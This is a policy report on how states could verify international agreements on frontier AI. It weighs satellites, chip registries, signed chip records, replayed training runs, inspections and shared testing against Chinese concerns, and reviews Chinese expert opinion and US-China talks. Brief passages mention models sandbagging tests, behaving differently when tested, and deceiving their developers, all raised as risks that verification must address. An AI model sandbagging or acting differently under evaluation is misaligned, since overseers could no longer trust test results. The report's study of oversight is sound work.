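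Inspectors of frontier AI could also do more damage than nuclear inspectors or auditors, because they might copy a model's weights. A visitor to a reactor cannot take the uranium unnoticed, and the papers from one audit concern only one company. The risk to the weights is a reason to use managed access rather than refuse inspection, but China's most detailed experience with managed access comes from chemical plants, where inspectors check whether a particular substance is present. A training run has no chemical signature, so inspectors would depend more on the developer's records.

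The old arrangements were slow. Nearly six years passed between the first end-use visits and the agreement on procedures, and the Kunming station took twelve years to be certified. China could agree to AI inspections in good faith, and developers could still train several generations of models before the rules for visits were settled.

The nuclear agreement depends on separating civilian from military work, which would also be difficult for AI. A reactor on China's list stays where it is, and the agency learns if China removes it from the list. The state-owned companies that left the New York Stock Exchange announced their departure. A developer, however, could move a training run from a commercial data centre to a military one without telling anybody, and inspectors counting the chips in the commercial building would still find the declared number.

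## Which ways of checking frontier AI would intrude most on a state?

Counting the chips in a declared data centre doesn't reveal what they are computing or whether the owner has more elsewhere. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to find out. Some need nothing from the host government, while others would station foreign inspectors in the building permanently.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of its longer technical paper, divides checking frontier AI into finding out where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board would also like independent confirmation that developers have tested their models properly, without harm to confidentiality. This is hard to do because today's checks either reveal little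 or intrude a good deal, and most designs that would protect secrets need years of work.

### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This is about 150 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate Nvidia's H100 reaches in practice.

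work per chip = (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

chips needed = (5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 145,000

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 chips of this class draw about 10 megawatts, so 145,000 would draw about 145 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment would bring the total to about 200 megawatts.

The table shows how much an outsider could learn about this run.

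| Fact about the run | From outside | With the host's consent |
|---|---|---|
| A very large data centre exists | Yes, from satellite images | The owner confirms it |
| It can draw about 200 megawatts | Roughly, from its cooling equipment | Meter readings give the exact figure |
| It holds about 145,000 chips | An estimate, from power and sales records | Inspectors count them |
| The chips are training a model and not answering users' questions | No | Chip records or sensors can show this |
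| The run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Only a rough upper limit | Records, backed by repeating parts of the run |
| The model has dangerous abilities | Not before its release | Testers can look for them |

An outsider can estimate the upper limit by assuming that every chip trained the same model for the full 100 days. This estimate still requires a guess about the hardware, since chips twice as efficient could do twice the work on the same power.

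How much checking intrudes on a state depends as much on the treaty's compute limit as on the method of checking. Koopmanschap and Barten compare published proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed in the example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000 chips, while one of 10²⁴ takes about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt. Under the lower limit, inspectors might enter universities and ordinary office buildings, while the higher limit would concern only the largest sites.

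### What satellites and power records show

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need special rules for hardware. Satellites are in the first group, which doesn't need the country's approval.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A row of tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building is unusual, whereas a smaller data centre's cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket. Their figure rests on one open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap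 and Barten think outsiders could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can also help reveal data centres, which draw a high, steady load day and night. Utilities hold the records, so foreign verifiers would normally need the host's help to get them. Cryptocurrency mines can look similar because they also draw steady power, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection but finds no published study of how often it raises false alarms.

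Public documents show more about who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. It attributes another 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to particular companies. The example run would need about an eighth of those.

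### Declarations, registries and location checks

The simplest request to a host government is for a list of its large data centres, with their owners, addresses and numbers of chips. The list would not be proof by itself, but verifiers could test it, and a false entry would itself be a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss such lists in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed. They consider the lists much less sensitive than records of what the chips do, but admit that an enemy could use one to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

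Governments could start making declarations at once. A US order issued in October 2023 required companies to report large training runs until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical way to confirm the figures developers report.

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from manufacture to disposal. It would show whether new chips had reached declared buildings, but not how they were used there. Ansari expects registries to be possible in the near term, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider them feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Three produce the high-speed memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to trace, and chips made in China would be missing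 unless Beijing opened its factories' records.

The registry could include location checks. A server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals nothing about the chip's computation, but it resembles the tracking that led Beijing to summon Nvidia over the H20.

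### Checking what the chips compute

Signed records would show much more. A chip with built-in security features would log its work and sign the log with a secret key that the chip's owner could neither read nor change. A verifier could then confirm that a particular model came from the declared code and data.

This method gives the most direct view of the computation, but the security features are not yet strong enough to rely on against a government. Baker and colleagues cite 55 weaknesses that Intel reported for 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Fixing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing millions of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that a related device, which counts each chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

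Each government would also have to trust the other's chip makers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. In some designs, chips would not just keep records but also stop working unless an outside authority renewed their licence. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone that power.

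Verifiers could instead repeat parts of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, retrains the model from the copy saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals were false, and the verifier could recognise every false record it checked, checking 60 intervals would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Repeating a thousandth of the example run would take about 145 chips running for 100 days.

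This confirms that a declared run took place as described, but it cannot reveal runs the developer didn't declare. Baker and colleagues would therefore add sensors that measure the chips' power use, to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The measurements are imprecise, so a small amount of undeclared work could go unnoticed. Researchers also have not fully solved the problem of forged records.

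If the run used Huawei chips, the verifier would need either Huawei hardware, which it might not trust, or a version of the code for other chips. Producing that version would be slow work for the developer, who might also see it as a further risk to its secrets.

Engineers have so far tried these methods only on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to record network traffic and repeat computations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies stand to benefit if the technology succeeds. A rack holds a few dozen chips, compared with 145,000 in the example.

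### Inspectors, interviews and shared tests

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, read their identity numbers, look for hidden rooms and install cameras. Ansari rates this method as ready, although the strictest version, which includes short-notice visits and dismantling sample chips, is not yet practical. Inspectors would still need the developer's records or sensor readings to know what the chips were doing.

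*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes one of the most intrusive arrangements in this literature. Under its draft treaty, each country accepts continuous on-site verification of all chip use in its declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body cannot be sure that the chips are doing only permitted work, the host country must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues compare this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a federal inspector present, although those inspectors work for the slaughterhouse's own government.

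Staff interviews are also possible now. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would depend on many people keeping quiet. Interviews can reveal contradictions and intentions that sensors would miss. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable interviews are, because that depends on how well the staff can lie. They also expect fewer people to be involved as AI takes over more of the work. Under the 2022 audit agreement, Beijing let American inspectors question accountants with Chinese officials taking part. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory might say very little under the same arrangement.

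Shared model testing can show whether a model helps users build weapons or attack computers, which a chip count cannot. Like published weights, test results do not show how much compute went into the model or whether the developer has a stronger one. Harack and colleagues also list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, among the unsolved problems.

Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used chip security features designed to let a tester examine a model without obtaining its weights and without the developer seeing the tester's questions. They expect skilled attackers could still break the current versions of these features.

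### How soon could verification start?

Researchers disagree about how soon verification could support a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think verification of many agreements is likely to be feasible "even if it is needed very soon", given political will and some help from the monitored countries.

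Estimates of how soon verification could begin probably differ in large part because they allow for different amounts of intrusion. Harack and colleagues assume that verification must protect even military and intelligence secrets. Verification could begin much sooner if governments accepted inspectors in every large data centre and the right to switch off any chips the inspectors could not account for. Governments that object to intrusion therefore have a reason to fund research into less intrusive methods, though waiting for those methods would also suit a government that wants to delay.

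### What would each method cost China?

The table rates the methods against four concerns that China's laws, statements and past decisions suggest. The ratings are rough judgements of each method in its basic form, without special protections.

| Method | Foreigners on Chinese soil | Weights and trade secrets | Military or state data | Dependence on US-made hardware | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
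| Declarations | None | Low | Medium | None | Ready |
| Satellite images | None | None | Low | None | In use |
| Power records | None | Low | Low | None | Ready for rough detection |
| Chip registry and location checks | Low | Low | Medium | High for checks built into US chips | Near-term |
| Signed records from chips | Low | Medium | High | High on US chips | Needs research |
| Repeating samples of a run | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Small pilots |
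| On-site inspection | High | Medium | High | None | Ready |
| Staff interviews | High | Medium | High | None | Ready |
| Shared model testing | Low | High | Low | Low to medium | Pilots |

On-site inspection and interviews would intrude most overall, particularly if the inspectors stayed on site. But a short visit to count chips might trouble a developer less than handing over saved copies of its model. China has also already admitted foreign inspectors to chemical plants and to the premises of companies that bought American computers.

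Beijing could not meet every purpose of verification with only the methods rated low for intrusiveness. Satellites, declarations and a registry help show where chips are, but a treaty that limited training would also need some evidence of what they compute. Baker and colleagues point out that a scheme is only as strong as its weakest part, because a government intending to cheat would exploit that part. China could still choose among the more intrusive methods, for example by allowing sensors instead of resident inspectors.

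### Devices that both sides build

Engineers from both countries could design simple recorders together and attach them to network cables or power supplies. Both governments would use the same design, watch the manufacturing and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be ready in as little as several months of focused work, partly because older chip factories, which are easier to supervise, could make them. Neither government would then have to trust a secret feature inside an Nvidia or Huawei chip.

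Baker and colleagues are more cautious, warning that either side could try to hide tools for spying or sabotage in the devices. Precise measurements might also require one device for every chip, which would mean 145,000 devices for the example run. One for each rack would be far cheaper but less accurate. Recording everything that passes between chips would mean redesigning network equipment whose makers guard the details closely.

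The recorder may contain a processor that both governments have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a method that does not need one. It would take a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a cluster (its input and output, or "I/O"). The fingerprints are raw evidence of how the chips were used, so someone would still have to check them against the declared work. The method does not address chips that a government never declared.

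### A neutral data centre

Neither government would want to send its models to the other for checking. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both would build and guard together, where verification would work as follows:

1. While a model trains in China, the hardware produces short codes that match the data, software and weights but do not reveal them.
2. The developer later sends an encrypted copy of this material to the neutral data centre.
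3. Computers there confirm that the copy matches the original codes, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless model.
4. They run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

The tests would take place away from the laboratory, but inspectors would still have to check the hardware at the Chinese site and monitor it afterwards. The main objection is that secrets would be concentrated in one building, which would also be a problem for Huang's proposed evaluation facility for WAICO. Harack and colleagues say that researchers have yet to work out how to protect such a building.

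The building's location would be contentious too. If it were in China, American developers would fear having their models seized in a crisis, and Chinese developers would fear the same if it were in a country friendly to Washington. Baker and colleagues describe a smaller alternative where the host controls the outer room and all communications, while the verifier supplies and runs the computers inside. This could keep the material in China, but an American verifier would probably bring American chips.

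A neutral building is of little use for checking military data, because an army would be unlikely to send the data there. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near it. For armed forces that run AI themselves, they suggest research into data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could check and monitor these, and the army could move them to an undisclosed place. They treat this as an open question, and an army might not accept a monitoring device that travelled with its computers.

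### Tests that answer only yes or no

A test can also be set up so that the only information to leave the building is whether the model meets the rule. This makes it almost impossible to copy the weights through the test, because a million yes-or-no answers contain at most a million bits, while the weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up more than five trillion. But a trade secret can be much shorter than a set of weights, and even one answer may reveal, for example, whether a developer trained its model on a particular dataset.

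The tests cause another difficulty, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, but one that doesn't know them cannot be sure that the test serves only its stated purpose. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They suggest that each side review the other's testing software before it runs, and that the testing equipment be open to examination while the questions stay secret.

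Fixed tests are also poorly suited to surprises, because their designers must anticipate every kind of model and result. A human examiner could follow up an odd finding, but would learn more about the model in the process. Baker and colleagues mention AI examiners whose memory the parties could erase afterwards, though it is unclear when such systems would be reliable enough. Under their proposal, an ambiguous result would lead first to a request for clarification, then to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. A government that agreed to a yes-or-no test might therefore have to admit inspectors later.

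## What do Chinese scientists, scholars and companies say about verification?

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have asked for much more outside checking than their government has. Since 2024 they and Western colleagues have signed statements in favour of international audits and of research into how states could check one another's training runs. Chinese scholars of AI governance differ mostly over who would design and run the tests. Chinese companies have promised to test their models but have offered little that a foreign government could check.

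### Red lines and auditors

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao and Zhang are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

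In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines". According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
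- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

To enforce these lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. National regulators would adopt matching requirements. International auditors would then decide whether each country's rules met the global standard, and companies from a country that failed could lose access to foreign markets. The auditors would examine regulators rather than laboratories, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise airlines. They might never enter a Chinese data centre, but losing markets would be a real penalty, so the proposal belongs at the enforcement end of the six steps.

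Some of the red lines are too vague to check. For example, inspectors have no way to measure an "undue" increase in a model's power. More than a year after the Beijing meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin was among those calling for further research to define red lines, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

The group went further in Venice in September 2024, in recommendations that Gardels prints in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own government that their systems would not cross the red lines. Governments would require independent audits before a model's release and give the auditors enough access to "staff, systems and records" to check the developer's claims. If a model came close to a red line, a government could also require outside experts to approve the developer's safety case before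 training continued. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm.

A new international body would bring the national safety authorities together and make sure states adopted minimum measures such as model registration. Over time it could set standards for verification, again with market access as the incentive. The signatories also wanted funds for verification research, so that states might one day check one another's declarations of large training runs. They suggested independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods.

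This is the most detailed support for verification that prominent Chinese scientists have signed. Its sequence also suits a government wary of foreigners, because national authorities come first and checks between states come later, if the research succeeds. The recommendations do not require foreign auditors.

In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Shanghai and discussed evidence that AI systems already deceive the people who build them. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the resulting statement called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate on standards and verification.

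The fifth statement, signed in London in April 2026, deals more narrowly with criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it proposes no international inspectors. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact" and not only voluntary promises. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination. The change may reflect urgency more than lost interest in verification. The signatories expected criminals to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and national agencies can act sooner than an international body that would first have to be created.

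The English text of Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) calls for the leading AI countries to develop "domestic" capacity to test models. The Chinese text uses *zizhu* ("autonomous" or "self-directed"), a word Chinese officials often use when they talk about depending less on foreign technology. A reader in Beijing could take the sentence as support for national testing without foreign help.

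### Who signed

The table shows some of the Chinese signatories of the 2024 and 2025 statements, with their posts taken mainly from the organisers' lists. A dash means the person is not on the list for that meeting.

| Signatory | Post | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua University and adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
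| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor at Tsinghua University | Yes | – | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | – |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu | Yes | – | – |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu | – | Yes | – |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance | Yes | – | – |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of the AI developer Stepfun | – | – | Yes |
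| Wei Kai | Head of the AI institute at a research academy under the industry ministry | – | – | Yes |

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is on the lists for the three meetings in the table. Wei Kai's signature is perhaps the most interesting for verification, because he works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI models and helps write China's standards. His colleague Hu Naying signed in Shanghai too.

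### An association without inspectors

Several of the same people lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It was launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews, describes it as a coalition of existing institutions. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, one of them CAICT. Its leading figures are Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and it uses Tsinghua's address and phone number.

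Its main job is to speak for China in international discussions of AI safety and to advise the government. In its founding document, the association called for cooperation among the world's AI safety institutes as well as through the UN, and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human survival, AI Frontiers reported in an article by the same three researchers. In July 2025 it hosted a session on safety at the World AI Conference. There Huo Fupeng, an official from China's main economic planning agency, said that its founders had set it up "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), no official had publicly confirmed this before. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, whose head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.)

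The association had official support but no powers over developers. When AI Frontiers described it in 2025, it had no staff or budget of its own and was not set up to test models. Many observers had expected China to create a testing institute after the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024.

Some of its members do have staff who test models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including AI that helps people make biological weapons, replicates itself or deceives its overseers. In a follow-up report, the laboratory's researchers examined 18 leading models for signs that they were nearing or crossing red lines. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese safety evaluations is sometimes unclear. Still, China would have competent people to run a joint test with foreigners.

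The association could introduce foreign experts to such people, but it could hardly receive inspectors. It lacks the authority of the government office that escorts chemical weapons inspectors, and nothing suggests that it could grant the approvals that Chinese data law requires. American partners would also face a complication, because the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List in March 2025. The listing allows non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage technical exchange, according to AI Frontiers.

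Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, though they also think its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe. A body that exists to represent China abroad may be useful for negotiating inspections, but carrying them out would require a different institution or a new mandate for this one.

### Proof before trust

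Among Chinese scholars, Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has made the fullest recent argument for verification. Dong (2026) opens *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* with Anthropic's release of its Mythos model to selected institutions in April 2026. Dong objects that the standards for calling the model dangerous came mainly from American institutions, and that access followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name".

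Dong believes this but still supports verification, rather than rejecting it as a cover for containing China. Dong argues that waiting for trust would help neither side, because Beijing cannot separate an American testing system from the interests of American companies, and Washington takes little comfort from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider has checked. Dong points out that the United States and the Soviet Union used seismic monitors, satellites and on-site inspections during the Cold War because they did not trust each other.

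Dong wants outside parties to run repeatable tests before a model's release, covering its most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, the system would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, showing which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm that something had happened without seeing the weights or the data. Dong accepts that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and concludes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

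Dong's essay differs greatly from the official texts, but it leaves out the hardest part of verification. Dong's checks cover finished models and their use, so they would not show how much compute a developer had used in training or whether it had an undeclared model in another building. Dong also does not say whether foreign inspectors should enter Chinese data centres. The essay is optimistic about the technology, given the weaknesses that Baker and colleagues describe in chip security features.

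Other Chinese scholars share Dong's suspicion of American rule-making but do not take it as far. Zhang and Chen, the Fudan scholars who wrote on "sovereign AI", complain that employees of American companies hold too many posts in the groups that set international standards. Their objection would be much weaker against tests that Chinese engineers had helped to write. Li Bin argues that an accurate count of nuclear weapons exposes the weaker side. This argument is harder to answer because it would apply even if the inspector were neutral.

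A third group puts shared rules and coordination before supervision. It includes Yao Xu of Fudan and Li Yan, the think-tank scholar who wrote about the UN's role. A governance initiative from Chinese scientific organisations is similar in tone. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* lists maintaining security, promoting balanced development and "building consensus" among the initiative's main elements. Liang Zheng, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, said at the same event that governance was falling behind the technology and that gaps in capability between countries were growing.

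Chinese economists and lawyers have also used stronger language. Liu Gang, chief economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Global Times that AI's privacy and security problems "require joint oversight by countries around the world", but he did not describe how that oversight would work. Jianyun Huang's plan for a model evaluation facility is much more specific, but states could choose whether to join.

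These positions overlap a good deal. Scholars who want common standards could accept verification later, since inspectors need an agreed definition of what they are checking. But standards can also replace verification if every country adopts the same test and nobody outside the country sees how it was run.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to test their own models for severe threats by attacking them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the text strongly resembled the commitments developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. CAICT, which runs the industry alliance behind the Chinese commitments, published an expanded version in July 2025 with the association's backing.

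The new version has seven commitments. The first five cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and openness about models. The sixth covers risks in "frontier fields", which it does not define. In the seventh, companies promise to join international discussions and share good practice, which would amount to voluntary reporting at most. As Concordia AI summarises them, none of the seven gives a foreign government or an international body a right to check anything.

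It isn't clear whether DeepSeek signed again. AI Frontiers lists it among important companies missing from the second round, but Concordia AI counts five new signatories "joining the original group of 17", which would include DeepSeek.

CAICT promised to follow up on the commitments through disclosure, testing and verification, according to Wang Miao (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home. These checks would be domestic, but thorough ones could give foreign governments something to examine. By late July 2025 CAICT had published summaries of 43 common practices online, but Concordia AI found them generic and short on detail about individual companies. The record on the Seoul commitments was worse. Compliance was patchy around the world, and AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

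The strongest support from industry comes from individuals. The head of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research endorsed an international audit tied to market access when they signed the Beijing statement. But signing a scientists' statement does not bind their companies, which would have to hand over the records for an audit.

The delay before release proposed in the London statement would affect Chinese developers more than most others. The signatories consider it especially important for models with open weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Many leading Chinese models have open weights. By signing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have therefore asked for a rule that could delay the releases on which much of China's influence in AI depends.

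Amodei spoke at the Security Council meeting of September 2026, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have done so.

### Do officials listen?

Several signatories are close to the government. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying was a senior diplomat. Singer and colleagues point out that academics in China often bring new ideas to officials who lack the technical background. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is a participant's account of a friendly meeting, so it is weak evidence of what the officials would agree to.

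Some people who advise the leadership but did not sign the statements also worry about losing control of AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned at the World AI Conference three months later that AI that directs its own training could develop in ways humans cannot predict or control.

A better test is whether the Dialogues' ideas later appeared in official texts.

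| Idea | In the Dialogues | In Chinese official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | From October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, earlier that month |
| Testing by level of risk | Venice, September 2024 | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Red lines | Beijing, March 2024 | White paper, June 2026 |
| Mutual recognition of safety assessments | Venice, September 2024 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |
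| Early warning | Venice, September 2024 | Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
| International audit or verification | Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | None |

Mutual recognition is the closest match, since the Action Plan appeared ten months after the Venice statement and applies the idea to the same subject. The others are weaker evidence. Chinese officials have long used "red line" for limits on the loss of farmland, and "early warning" is an ordinary term in disaster planning. Officials proposed human control and risk-based testing first, so the scientists may have taken these ideas from the government.

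Tsinghua published the Chinese version of the London statement, which uses the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), seven weeks before Xi used the word in Shanghai. It is hard to judge whether the statement influenced him, because officials already had this fear. China's ambassador had warned the Security Council about a "runaway horse" in 2023.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the association's view that AI governance "requires the collective attention and participation of countries around the world". A government could agree with that and still refuse to admit inspectors, so campaigners for a treaty can easily read too much into such language.

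Chinese officials seem to have adopted the scientists' terms for risks and tests, or to have arrived at them independently, but not the scientists' proposals for checks by outsiders. They had time to consider those proposals, since the Venice statement was two years old and Dong's essay nearly six weeks old when Fu Cong addressed the Security Council in September 2026. The accounts of his speech do not mention verification.

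## Have talks between Washington and Beijing made room for verification?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Nothing they had announced by early December 2026 would let either government check what the other tells it.

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

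In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government proposed a way to verify compliance, which would be very hard. Nuclear command procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and a government could show inspectors its software and change it after they left. The pledge also required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand the decision to a machine.

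### A subject for trade negotiators

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the first meeting they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The American news site NOTUS reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a safety protocol that would cover who gets to use AI. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which Beijing could see as a reason to say little.

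The new talks began during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit in September. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

Trade officials had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva. The trade officials may be better placed to negotiate a deal on inspections, because they can offer tariff cuts or technology in return. China accepted procedures for end-use visits in 2004 partly because it wanted more American technology. But a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The current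 trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### "Super intelligence" or AI?

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. They agree on the main points. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for communicating about incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts give the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement on terms, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The accounts also differ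 slightly on the date of the next meeting, which is "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

Because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, the name hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter in a treaty. Researchers usually reserve the word for a future system far more capable than any human, so a limit on "superintelligence" might apply to no existing model, while a limit on "AI" could apply to a spam filter. Negotiators would need a definition based on something inspectors could measure, such as the compute used in training.

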